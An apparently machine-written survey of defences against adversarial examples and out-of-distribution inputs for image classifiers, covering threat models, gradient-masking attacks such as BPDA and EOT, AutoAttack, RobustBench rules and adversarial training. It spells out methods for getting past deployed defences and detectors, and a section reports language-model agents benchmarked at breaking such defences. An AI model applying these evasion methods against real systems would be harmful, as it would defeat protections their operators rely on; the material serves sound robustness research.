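# Defences against adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs in deep learning

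## How inputs break a classifier, and what a defence can do

Neural networks classify images, sound and text accurately as long as the inputs resemble their training data. Two kinds of input don't meet that condition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data and often belongs to none of the model's classes. In both cases the model still returns an answer, often with high confidence. Researchers have worked on defences against both for more than a decade, mostly with image classifiers, where anyone can see whether an alteration has changed what the picture shows.

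### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a chain of functions. The image enters as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled here from 0 to 1. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear step. The outputs of the inner layers are called activations. They form the network's latent space, and an image's coordinates in that space are its features. The last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

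The classifier's probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so it cannot answer "none of these". Anyone who has the weights can also compute a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Most attacks use this gradient to adjust the pixels, much as training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

Research in this field often uses three image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. SVHN consists of digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers.

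### Adversarial examples

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x. An adversarial example for x is an input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The bars stand for a measure of distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Some definitions also require that the classifier labelled the original x correctly. The budget has to be small enough that the true class stays the same, because otherwise a changed label would not be a mistake.

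The size of an attacker's change is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, so an ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, set the budgets that most papers now use: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change every number by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 budget instead lets an attacker change a single number by half its range, or all 3,072 by about two levels each.

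The systematic study of such attacks began in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files. Their attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal might corrupt it. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who had no access to the classifier and trained a substitute on just 100 files did nearly as well. Neural networks seemed harder to evade, mainly because their output was so flat in places that the gradient gave no direction to follow. When the team added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack had some success against neural networks too.

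In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that small changes to an image could make deep classifiers mislabel it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label for each image and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, label assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

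Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much larger. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel took accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but still left 51% correctly classified. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples computed for one network fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different images. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% between pairs of their digit classifiers.

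Why should such small changes matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a calculation about linear models. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, and let an attacker change each input by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. No change then cancels another, and the score moves by

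ε × (the sum of the absolute weights).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so if a linear classifier's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values sum to 30.72. Changing every input by ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. If the score is a logit, this increase multiplies the odds of its class by about 2.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight had magnitude 0.01, choosing the sign of each change by coin toss would typically move the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less. The gap widens with the number of inputs, so at the same per-pixel limit, an attacker gains more over random changes on larger images.

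Goodfellow and colleagues carried the idea over to deep networks by treating them as roughly linear near each image. Their fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the error. On a CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 0.1, the method produced errors on 87% of test images, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (Taking many small steps in place of one gives projected gradient descent, the attack at the centre of modern adversarial training.)

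The success of the fast-gradient method does not prove the linear explanation, which is at best partial for deep networks. Many deep networks are exactly linear within small patches of input space and bend where the patches meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the patches along straight lines away from an image and found more bending in the fast-gradient direction than in random ones, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. The arithmetic still holds for linear models, and it shows how tiny changes can add up.

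### What the attacker may do and know

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they may change and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove the defence wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Goals also differ by setting. A malware author, for example, only wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless.

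A white-box attacker has the model and all its weights. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. An attacker who cannot query the model can build the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders, like cryptographers, should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and should keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as fresh random numbers. An attack designed with this full knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

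*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) questions whether this is realistic, since companies guard their weights and can limit queries, which leaves transfer from a substitute model as the main practical threat. The paper reports nine attacks across 181 models and finds that it helps an attacker to know whether the target has a defence at all. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks built on an undefended substitute removed 49 percentage points more accuracy, on average, than those built on the best defended substitute. Against defended models, even the least effective defended substitute removed 4.6 points more than an undefended one. Secrecy therefore has some value, but the secret is only whether a defence exists, which an attacker may guess, and a defence that survives a white-box attack does not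 depend on it.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are a simplification, because a real attacker could rotate the image, put a sticker on the object or rewrite the file. Carlini and colleagues concede that the budgets match real threats poorly but defend them as a minimum, because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. The budgets were first used on small classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same definitions to models that answer questions about images.

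### Out-of-distribution inputs

Training data comes from a distribution that covers certain cameras, places and classes in certain proportions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, which can differ in two ways. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) illustrates both with a cat and dog classifier whose training images show dogs sitting on grass. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a familiar class in a new style, which is called covariate shift. The right answer is still "dog", and a better classifier would give it. A fox is a new class, which is called semantic shift, and neither label is right.

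Most work on OOD detection concerns new classes. Researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset and use another as the outside data. *GIT* (2023), a detection method, uses SVHN as outside data for a CIFAR-10 classifier and vice versa. This is a fairly easy test because the house numbers in SVHN look nothing like the animals and trucks in CIFAR-10. An unknown class that resembles a known one, as a fox resembles a dog, is harder to detect.

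Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They repeatedly mutated random images and kept those that a network assigned to some class with a higher probability than before. Against a digit classifier, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well on the ImageNet network, reaching a median confidence of 22% after 20,000 rounds, but regular patterns of stripes and shapes reached a median of 88%.

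Their explanation is that a classifier learns the boundaries between classes but not the extent of each class. The region labelled "starfish" may stretch far beyond anything that looks like a starfish, and an image in that region gets a high probability if it is far from any boundary. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. Fifteen rounds did not help the digit classifier, since new fooling images kept appearing, but a single round for ImageNet cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. The fooling images came from a deliberate search, as adversarial examples do, but the explanation applies equally to a strange photograph that nobody designed.

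### How to score a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Ideally, one would also know the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Random tests will not reveal this second share, because an attacker deliberately searches for faults that random tests are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion tries. Computing the share exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size.

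Researchers can put bounds on the share of images a classifier gets right under every possible attack within a given budget. Robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under a stated attack, is an upper limit because a better attack might break more images. Certified accuracy, the share classified correctly and proved stable within a stated radius, is a lower limit because a prediction may be stable without anyone having a proof. If 60% of images survive the best known attack and 40% are certified for the same budget, the true share is between 40% and 60%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confidently wrong prediction can have a valid certificate, since a certificate proves only that the prediction is stable.

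Detectors need different measures. A detector gives each input a score and rejects those beyond a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly rejects. AUROC is the chance that a random bad input scores as more suspicious than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers all possible thresholds, a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold chosen for use. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a detector that used a CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability as the score and SVHN as the outside data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the same detector caught only 32% of the SVHN images.

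Many OOD papers treat normal inputs as the "positive" class, so a false positive in those papers is an OOD input that the detector accepted as normal.

### Where a defence can act

The first place to defend a classifier is in training, where developers can show the network attacked images with their correct labels. This changes the weights and adds little computation once the model is in use, but it usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.7% on such images, against 94.0% for undefended ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%. The defended and undefended groups contain different architectures, so the defence may not account for the whole gap. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and finds that the newest robust models have narrowed the gap but still trail substantially, especially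 on harder datasets.

Another defence is a certificate, which proves that no attack, known or future, can change the prediction within a given radius of the input. Finding the exact radius is impractical for large networks, so methods compute a smaller one, either by taking a vote among the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the image or by bounding how much the weights can amplify a change.

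A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects suspicious inputs. This suits inputs that have no right label, but the user gets no answer for a rejected input, and false alarms can outnumber correct detections when bad inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is bad, a detector that catches every bad input but has a 5% false positive rate rejects about fifty normal inputs for each bad one.

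Finally, purification processes the image to remove any perturbation. The result then goes to the classifier, so the user always gets a label. It is hard to remove the attacker's change without also losing details that the classifier relies on.

### Two problems, sometimes one detector

An opponent alters an adversarial image of a cat to fool the classifier, but the correct label is still "cat", and adversarial training, robustness proofs and purification all aim to recover it. A fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier usually involves no opponent and has no correct label among the available classes. Making the classifier more stable would only make it call the fox a dog more consistently. Evaluation also differs, because average performance on a test set is informative for OOD inputs, but average performance against old attacks reveals little about how a defence will handle an opponent who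 picks a new one.

Even so, there are reasons to want one detector for both. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of both problems together, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) argue that a single mechanism takes fewer resources to run, is easier to maintain and leaves less to secure. There is also no way to control which kind of input a deployed system will receive. Lee and colleagues made the technical case by treating both kinds as "abnormal samples" that lie far from the training data in latent space. This is plausible for adversarial examples because they barely change the pixels but must shift the features enough to change the label, so there is a change to detect in the features even where there may not be one in the pixels.

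However, that movement need not end anywhere unusual, because an attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that produces both the wrong label and ordinary-looking features. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish two settings. In most work on joint defences, the adversarial examples target only the classifier, while a separate line of research studies inputs altered to get past an OOD detector. Good results in the first setting do not carry over to the second. The second is also little harder for the attacker, who follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the gradient of the classifier's error.

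## Published defences re-tested by attackers who know them

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and for years most of them used attacks designed for undefended networks. When others attacked the same defences with full knowledge of how they worked, most failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a cycle that has lasted more than a decade. In an early round in 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors.

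A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) published the re-test that best explained the failures, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning they spoiled the gradients that attacks follow without making the model more robust. Adversarial examples still existed within the budget, but the usual search no longer found them. The team's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, always within the threat model that the defenders had set.

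| Defence | Images | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered, partly random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | random | 0% |
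| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | handwritten digits | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. Cascade adversarial training, for instance, was tested with about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and its 15% accuracy was close to the 16% its developers had claimed.

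### Recovering a usable gradient

To compute a gradient, software runs the image forward through the network, then works backwards from the output to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. If even one step has a slope of zero or an undefined slope, the product is useless. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

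The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, but on the way back replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that roughly resembles it. For thermometer encoding, a ramp stands in for each jump. Many other defences process the image lightly before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. If g is the processing and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that g has a slope of one:

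gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. The replacement belongs only in the backward pass. When the team also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

BPDA reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding alone to 0%, compared with 50% under the defenders' own attack. The defenders had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30% with a stronger attack, which the network had not learned to resist because it had been trained against a weak one. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves well above 30%.

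Randomness causes a different difficulty. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classification, so a change that worked for one draw might fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. The attacker draws n random versions t₁, …, tₙ of the processing and follows

(1/n) × (sum of the gradients of f(tᵢ(x))),

which estimates the gradient of the average output. The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw. The defenders had called an attack over all the resizing patterns "computationally impossible", and their strongest attempt left 32.8% accuracy. EOT left none, even when the team counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

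Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop, such as one that repeatedly adjusts the image until it resembles the training data. Multiplying a hundred slopes of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, and multiplying a hundred slopes of 1.1 gives almost 14,000. The attacker can avoid this by searching over another variable z and setting the image x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop g leaves unchanged. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the loop. This would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the real one slightly alters even those images, so the team fell back on BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

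Defenders can check for gradient masking themselves. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Increasing the allowed perturbation should also raise the attacker's success rate, which should reach 100% when the perturbation is unlimited. Thermometer encoding failed one of these checks in its developers' own results. Adversarial images built on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

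### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each built on a different idea, and circumvented all thirteen. Most added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen groups of defenders accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

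This time the attackers needed no new techniques. Many defenders had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but hadn't adapted the attack to their own. Others had chosen an attack objective that could reach its maximum without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defence and added complications only when that failed.

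Several of the thirteen defences were detectors. To attack these, the team often picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its activations at some inner layer matched those of the ordinary image. A detector that uses that layer then receives the features of a normal image. This method is relevant to any defence that works in latent space.

One defence in the set, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input changes which activations are kept, so the output jumps. The team found that black-box searches can work better than gradients for objectives this hard to differentiate.

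No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a practical problem for reviewers and users, because having experts attack every new defence takes a lot of time.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) offered a fixed test that anyone can run. They started from projected gradient descent, the standard many-step attack, and found two common reasons it fails.

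One weakness of standard PGD is its fixed step size, which the user has to choose. Auto-PGD starts with a step size twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have helped, or if the best result has not improved, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

The other is the objective. Most attacks try to increase cross-entropy, the usual training error, whose gradient shrinks as the network grows more confident. If the logit of the correct class leads all the others by 110, the other classes' probabilities are too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, and the gradient is exactly zero. A developer can produce such a lead, even by accident, by multiplying all the logits by a constant, which changes no label. Croce and Hein therefore added a second objective, the difference of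 logits ratio. For a correctly classified image with logits z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ and so on, its basic form is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

The difference of logits ratio is −0.5 for logits of 8, 5 and 2, and it stays the same when they are scaled up to 800, 500 and 200. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 80% when it used cross-entropy as its loss and to 41% when it used a targeted version of the ratio.

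AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on each of these two objectives with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead changes the image at random, keeping the changes that help according to the class scores. The user has nothing to tune because the step sizes adjust automatically and Croce and Hein fixed everything else in advance, including 100 steps for each gradient attack and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because each attack can fail badly on some model. On one defence, Auto-PGD left 89% accuracy with cross-entropy but 0% with the ratio objective.

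Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points for 13 and by more than thirty for eight. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the published accuracy. With expectation over transformation (EOT) added, the test also lowered all nine results for randomized defences.

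Much of this re-testing can be automated, at least for ordinary classifiers. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test, since a defence may score well just because the four attacks were unsuited to it.

### The RobustBench rules and what they leave out

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts entries to models on which the test is usually reliable. Croce and colleagues set three rules:

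- The model's gradients with respect to the input must not generally be zero.
- The model must give the same output each time for the same input.
- The model must not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image.

These rules exclude designs that produce shattered, random and vanishing gradients, respectively. New entries also need a public paper, and their developers must share the weights with the maintainers, who run the test themselves.

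RobustBench's rules exclude whole families of defences from its leaderboard. Purification often uses randomness or a loop, and a detector that rejects inputs instead of labelling them doesn't fit a test that counts correct labels. According to RobustBench's software documentation, methods with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, can break the rules and still be robust.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model follows the rules for the test. K-winners-take-all had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than ten points beyond the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking, so Croce and colleagues ran it again from 30 random starting points instead of one. Accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points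 beyond the gradient attacks.

Another weakness of a fixed test is that developers can tune their defences to it, knowingly or not. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy for each model. A good score applies only to the threat model tested.

### Language models as attackers

If too few experts have time to re-test defences, software agents might do it instead. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models can break defences on their own. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 46 papers and 51 implementations. They also added 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness, which present defences from the literature in deliberately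 simple code.

An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was also a poor predictor of success on real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%.

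Much of the gap comes from the state of the code. In a March 2025 version of the study, Carlini and colleagues split the attack into four stages and recorded how far Claude Sonnet 3.7, then their best agent on real defences, got with the 51 implementations. It got 31 to run as a simple function from image to class probabilities, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and completed a many-step attack on 11. It therefore failed on 20 defences before it could test their robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the outdated first version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The later stages failed because defences masked their gradients, a problem familiar from 2018. The agent followed these gradients anyway and never found a fix.

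The 63% that survived are therefore not known to be robust. Some may be, but others survived only because their code was awkward to work with. A successful attack also does not always refute the original defence, because the team sometimes ran a simplified version of it.

The scores are also old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's public log of attacks, covers no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the conference paper's figures date from mid-2025. The main obstacle for agents was working with unfamiliar code, and they have become far better at it since then, so they could probably break a much larger share of the defences today. The closest newer evidence is *Claudini* (2026), which reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

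### Does the test give the attacker too much?

Defenders often reply that real attackers rarely have the model's weights, let alone every detail of the defence. One team in the 2018 re-test, which had protected ImageNet classifiers by rebuilding each image from patches of clean ones, told Athalye and colleagues that the method might hold up better against an attacker who didn't know exactly how the patching worked. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests whether defences that fall to a white-box attacker could still stop a weaker one, running nine of them against black-box attackers of varying strength.

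The defences re-tested in 2018 and 2020 had claimed white-box robustness, so it was fair to test them against attackers who knew them. A defender who only wants to stop weaker attackers can say so and be tested on that. Athalye and colleagues would still assume that any attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a model more robust.

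The argument that real attackers won't have the model's weights is especially weak for defences that mask gradients, because masking hinders attackers who have the weights more than those who don't. Square Attack needs only the class scores, yet it reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence more than any of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks did. Limiting queries would hinder Square Attack, but not the transfer of adversarial examples from a substitute model. Transfer had already shown thermometer encoding to be vulnerable before anyone worked around its masked gradients.

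## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

Adversarial training, which teaches a network the correct labels of attacked images, showed no sign of gradient masking in the 2018 re-test, and the leading models on RobustBench still rely on it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form by writing the goal as one formula:

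minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the training error, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. If the worst-case error were close to zero for an image, no permitted attack on that image could succeed. But an attack finds only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so the formula states a goal and proves nothing about the finished network. (Certified training minimises an upper bound instead.)

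### One training step

The attack inside the loop is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box of permitted images around x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(gradient of L at xₜ) ).

Each step moves every colour value by α in whichever direction raises the error. The projection Π then moves any value outside the box back to the nearest edge.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of α = 2/255. On a scale of 0 to 255, the attack can therefore move a colour value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient there is positive, the first step takes it to 107. If the gradient stays positive, the second step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once. After the seventh step, the software adjusts the weights to lower the error on the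 attacked image, then discards the image. The next time training reaches the same photograph, the weights have changed and the attack starts from a new random point.

The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack has found its true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the error on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

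To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for five test images from each of two datasets. The runs ended in many different places, but the error at those places was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained in this way. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy under a good 40-step PGD attack was only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

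The first CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 64.2% against attacks transferred from a separately trained copy.

Network size mattered more in PGD training than in ordinary training. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the right side of a boundary, while a robust one has to fit the whole box of allowed perturbations around the image on that side, which takes a more complicated boundary. Some small networks that learned the ordinary task well assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

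### Why one step is not enough

Seven attack steps make training several times slower, so a single step is tempting. In symbols, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of L at x).

Single-step training with FGSM works when the budget is small, because the error rises almost linearly across the box and one step lands near the worst point. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 74.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at ε = 2/255. At ε = 12/255, the same method gives 0% robust accuracy, while clean accuracy is still 80.2%.

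This collapse can happen suddenly during training. FGSM produces a narrow set of attacked images, and the network can learn to handle only those. The loss surface curves so that a full step reaches a point the network classifies correctly, while other points in the box still fool it. This is unintended gradient masking, and a developer who checks only clean accuracy and one-step attacks will miss it. A random start before the single step did not prevent the collapse at 12/255. Two modified versions of the method, one with stronger noise and one with a different step rule, kept 30% and 32%.

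### TRADES and its weight

Mądry's method trains only on attacked images. TRADES, a widely used alternative from 2019, trains on both versions and separates two ways of failing. A network may get the original image wrong, or it may get the original right and change its answer under attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, describe the loss as the ordinary error plus a penalty on the difference between the two predictions:

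cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β × KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ).

p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original image, and x′ is the permitted image that makes the second term largest. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. Suppose the network gives a cat photograph 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and the attack shifts this to 60% and 40%. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the penalty is 1.13, so making the two predictions agree can lower the loss far more than raising the 90% can.

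Raising β usually increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but past some point both can fall. Wu, Song and colleagues tested values from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% over that range, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and fell to 70.7% at β = 6. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found β = 5 to be best.

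### Robust overfitting

Longer training can make a network less robust. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test images usually peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues and the network learns to resist attacks on its particular training images.

One remedy for overfitting is to stop training early. A 2023 training recipe that many later teams copied sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them after every pass through the data, and keeps the weights that perform best on them. Another remedy is to train on more data, and additional images have been the main source of progress. The theory is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound on the gap between training and test error in which one term grows with the number of training steps and does not shrink as the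 dataset grows. However, the real gap may be far smaller than this bound.

### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Generated images in place of extra photographs | 88.7% | 66.1% |
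| 2023 | Better generated images and a modified network | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Training settings chosen by scaling laws | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | A large vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

All rows use ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. The first score comes from 20-step PGD and the others from AutoAttack, so the early progress was probably slightly larger than it looks.

Robust training needs many more images than CIFAR-10's 50,000, but the additional ones can have labels from an ordinary classifier instead of from people. The 2019 score comes from *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that contains an older copy of the leaderboard. The 2020 and 2021 scores come from a leaderboard snapshot in *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness. Those two networks share a convolutional architecture, WideResNet-70-16, so generated images had become as effective as real ones for improving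 robustness, though not clean accuracy.

The generated images come from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce a picture. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the gains of 2023 to better diffusion models. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. Trained on CIFAR-10 photographs alone, it had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, its accuracy under attack rose to 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well.

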